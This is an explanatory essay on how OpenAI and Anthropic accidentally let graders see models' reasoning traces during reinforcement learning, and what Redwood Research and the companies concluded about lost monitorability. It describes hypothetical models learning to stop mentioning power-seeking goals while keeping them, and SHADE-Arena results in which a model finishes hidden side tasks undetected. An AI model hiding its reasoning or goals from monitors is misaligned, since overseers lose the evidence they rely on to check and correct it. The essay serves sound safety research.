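In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders in its reinforcement learning had access to the reasoning traces of the models they were scoring. The graders were language models that read a transcript and gave it a score, which influenced the reward. OpenAI found the problem after it built a system to detect trace grading automatically and ran it on past training.

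The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts at training tasks. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, which assessed them in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had three kinds of evidence that the grading did little harm.

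OpenAI compared scores from graders that could see the trace with scores from graders that couldn't. The two kinds of grader disagreed about as often as two graders without the trace did when their prompts differed slightly, so seeing the trace had no detectable effect in this comparison.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability, using a set of 13 evaluations it had published in December 2025. These test whether a monitor can tell from the trace, for example, that a model used a hint or exploited a flaw in its reward. The score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected. It did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

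OpenAI also ran separate experiments in which it deliberately graded traces and checked whether their properties changed, such as how confident they sounded. Various amounts of training did not change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments exposed more attempts to grading than the training of any of the released models did.

OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agrees, and its reviewer estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the news would otherwise have caused.

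### What OpenAI's checks could not rule out

The checks could still miss effects that are too small or too specific to detect. Redwood Research gives a hypothetical case in which, in 0.1% of the affected attempts, the model mentions in its trace that it wants power for itself, and the grader lowers the reward only in those attempts. The model could then learn to stop mentioning this goal while still having it.

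Neither main check would be likely to reveal the change. If two graders without the trace disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the trace changes 1% of the scores, let alone 0.1%. The monitorability score could also stay the same, because the model would still mention reward exploits and hints as often as before.

Whether such rare events could retrain a model depends on the scale of the training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood's reviewer supposes, for illustration, that it involved ten trillion tokens. The affected grader would then have scored about 150 billion tokens. If seeing the trace changed 1% of its scores, about 1.5 billion tokens would have come with some pressure on the trace. In the hypothetical case with 0.1%, the figure would be 150 million. (The review gives the affected share in this case as 1.5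 in 10,000, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000. The larger figure belongs to the 1% case.)

Even the smaller total is a lot of text, but nobody knows how much pressure it takes to suppress a rare statement. The reviewer assumes that a weak influence on the reward works like a strong influence on proportionally fewer examples, and knows of no strong evidence against this. OpenAI's deliberate experiments are the most relevant evidence, and Redwood finds them compelling for the properties they tested. However, a model might stop admitting to an unusual goal much sooner than it changes how confident it sounds, which the experiments did not test.

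Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the grading taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking or similarly concerning things. Even if it did, a monitor would probably catch harmful actions, because the model would need to plan them in its trace. The main loss would be evidence about the model's goals, and that loss could also affect later models trained on its outputs.

This assessment relies partly on trust in OpenAI, whose staff told Redwood they thought the hypothetical case was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They also added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. Redwood says the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

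### Anthropic's exposed traces

Anthropic had said that it didn't train on reasoning traces. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that describes its tests of the model, to clarify that it had kept to this practice (Anthropic, 2025). In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way.

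Two months later, in April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reported that a technical error had let reward code see traces in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a training task) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model with a limited release. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The update repeats the earlier assurance, but now says that Anthropic does not "generally" train models in such ways.

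The 8% measures only exposure to the error, which would not necessarily have changed the reward. A program that only checks whether a file exists would give the same reward whatever the trace said. But in some cases the reward came from a learned model of human preference, whose score could easily depend on the wording of a trace. Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

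Anthropic published new estimates in its August 2026 Risk Report, which the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. They give the share of episodes used in training in which the trace was exposed:

| Model | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

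The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, possibly because the new figures count only episodes that Anthropic trained on, but the list of affected models is longer. Anthropic acknowledged that it found more such leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. thezvi treats all the figures as lower bounds.

### Signs of damage in Mythos Preview

Anthropic has separate tests for whether a model can reason without showing its reasoning and whether it can keep a secret. Grading a model's reasoning during training may affect these two abilities differently.

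To test for hidden reasoning, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's traces on mathematics problems with paraphrases and found that the model did no worse. This suggests that the model was probably not using the exact wording as a code. Lanham and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about a much older model. Anthropic argues that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the trace, the model can't be doing more step-by-step reasoning about it than fits into a single run of the network. It doesn't claim this about shorter reasoning, and it says that monitoring traces is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general.

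The result on SHADE-Arena, the test of secret-keeping, was more worrying. A model must complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main task, and a monitor tries to catch it. In attempts with long traces, earlier models succeeded undetected about 0% of the time, compared with about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic described this as a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its traces. On a similar private test, Mythos Preview scored slightly above or below Opus, depending on the setting.

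By August, Anthropic had reached a firmer conclusion. According to thezvi's summary, the company cites the SHADE-Arena results and believes the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview. It did not see evidence that the traces had become less faithful. Both can be true because a model can get better at leaving something out of its reasoning when told to, without doing so more often in ordinary use.

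### Redwood's criticism of Anthropic

Redwood published its criticism after the April disclosure, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It counts the error disclosed in April as one of three incidents. In another, traces from Claude Opus 4 had been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether avoiding this was a priority. In the third, an error had exposed less than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

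Redwood worries more about the error being repeated than about the harm to any one model. Anthropic plans to judge whether future models are safe partly by testing them, and it learns little from a test if training has accidentally taught the model to pass. The same kind of mistake could lead Anthropic to train models on other tests it means to keep out of training. Redwood expects such errors to become more common as companies hand more of their development work to AI systems.

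Redwood says a few hours' work should have been enough to notice the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of examples contain a reasoning trace, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none is about 1 in 4,000. But Anthropic later estimated the rate for Opus 4.6 at 0.2%, and at that rate a sample of 100 would include a trace only 18% of the time. If that estimate is right, this part of the criticism is too harsh for Opus 4.6, though it still holds for Mythos Preview.

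Redwood's other suggestion would work better for rare leaks. A program could take thousands of recorded attempts, replace the trace in each one, leave everything else the same, and check whether the reward changes. If a leak affects 0.1% of attempts, the program would need to test about 3,000 random attempts to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. Anthropic's leaks were concentrated in particular kinds of task, so testing a few attempts from every training environment could find them with fewer tests.

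Redwood also credited Anthropic for disclosing the incidents and noted that the company's safety case didn't rely much on readable traces. It didn't regard the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. The same post, published shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own traces free of training pressure.

In its August report, Anthropic addresses some of this criticism by giving estimates for each model and acknowledging the damage to Mythos Preview. According to a summary on the investment platform Webull, Anthropic has introduced controls meant to keep exposure below 0.1% of episodes.

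### Estimating the effect without a control

To measure how trace grading affected a model, a developer would need to retrain it in the same way with the traces hidden from the graders. OpenAI's rerun for GPT-5.4 Instant comes closest to this, and it is useful evidence that the grading did not greatly lower that model's monitorability score. It is weaker evidence about GPT-5.4 Thinking, and a single rerun can't show how much scores vary between runs by chance. OpenAI raised this problem in its 2025 study, where it trained each model in a series only once and suspected that chance explained why one of them didn't fit the trend.

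Without a rerun, a developer can compare a model with itself at earlier points in training, but a steady monitorability score doesn't prove that grading had no effect. In a 2025 study, OpenAI followed two large reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps. If ordinary training would have raised a model's score from 0.70 to 0.75, and trace grading lowered it by 0.05, the score would stay at 0.70 and the comparison wouldn't show the loss.

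Comparing different models has the opposite problem, because it can make grading look responsible for changes that have other causes. Mythos Preview had far more exposed episodes than Opus 4.6 and was better at keeping secrets, as one would expect if grading were the cause. But Anthropic says the capability gap between these models is larger than the gap between its previous releases, and a more capable model may control its traces better whether or not anyone has graded them. The rise from 0% to 3.8% therefore doesn't show by itself how much the exposure contributed.

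Developers can measure the effect on the grader much more reliably, even after training, by having it score the same attempts with and without the trace and comparing the rewards. Redwood Research asked OpenAI for the average difference, divided by how much rewards normally vary, which would show how much of the training signal came from the trace. A difference near zero would be good evidence of safety if the comparison were precise enough to detect rare cases. A larger difference would show pressure on the reasoning, but not how the model had responded to it.

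### Current policies and the pressure they leave in place

OpenAI and Anthropic now have similar stated policies. OpenAI describes the trace as a private space where a model should be able to think without punishment, and it has called on other developers to help preserve monitorability. It also now checks automatically for accidental grading. Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitors that read traces or the model's internal states. Its April statement listed two exceptions: the accidental exposure and a filter that could read traces when selecting transcripts from older models for supervised fine-tuning.

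DeepSeek used a language reward and a readability filter for R1. Both depend on the form of a reasoning trace, and neither penalises the model for admitting to misbehaviour. But they still favour traces that look good to a reader, which OpenAI and Anthropic try to avoid doing.

Reasoning traces can still come under indirect pressure when a developer has a policy against grading them. Early in training, Anthropic's models learn from transcripts of older models, which learned from still older ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also trains some models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a model could learn to leave things out of its reasoning even if its own traces were never graded.

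Rewards for the answer can also change the trace. A model uses the same weights for both, so if training teaches it to avoid certain statements in its answers, it may start to avoid them in its traces too. Length limits favor writing down less of the reasoning. OpenAI adds that a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-reward answers, even when the grader scores only the answer.

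Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that this kind of spillover matters more than the accidents. He thinks Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't clearly separate their traces from their answers and sometimes think in the answer, where graders are supposed to look. This is an informed impression rather than a measurement. In its review of OpenAI, Redwood Research concludes from the same concern that companies and outside critics shouldn't focus too heavily on preventing direct grading, because traces could become hard to monitor even if developers prevented it completely.
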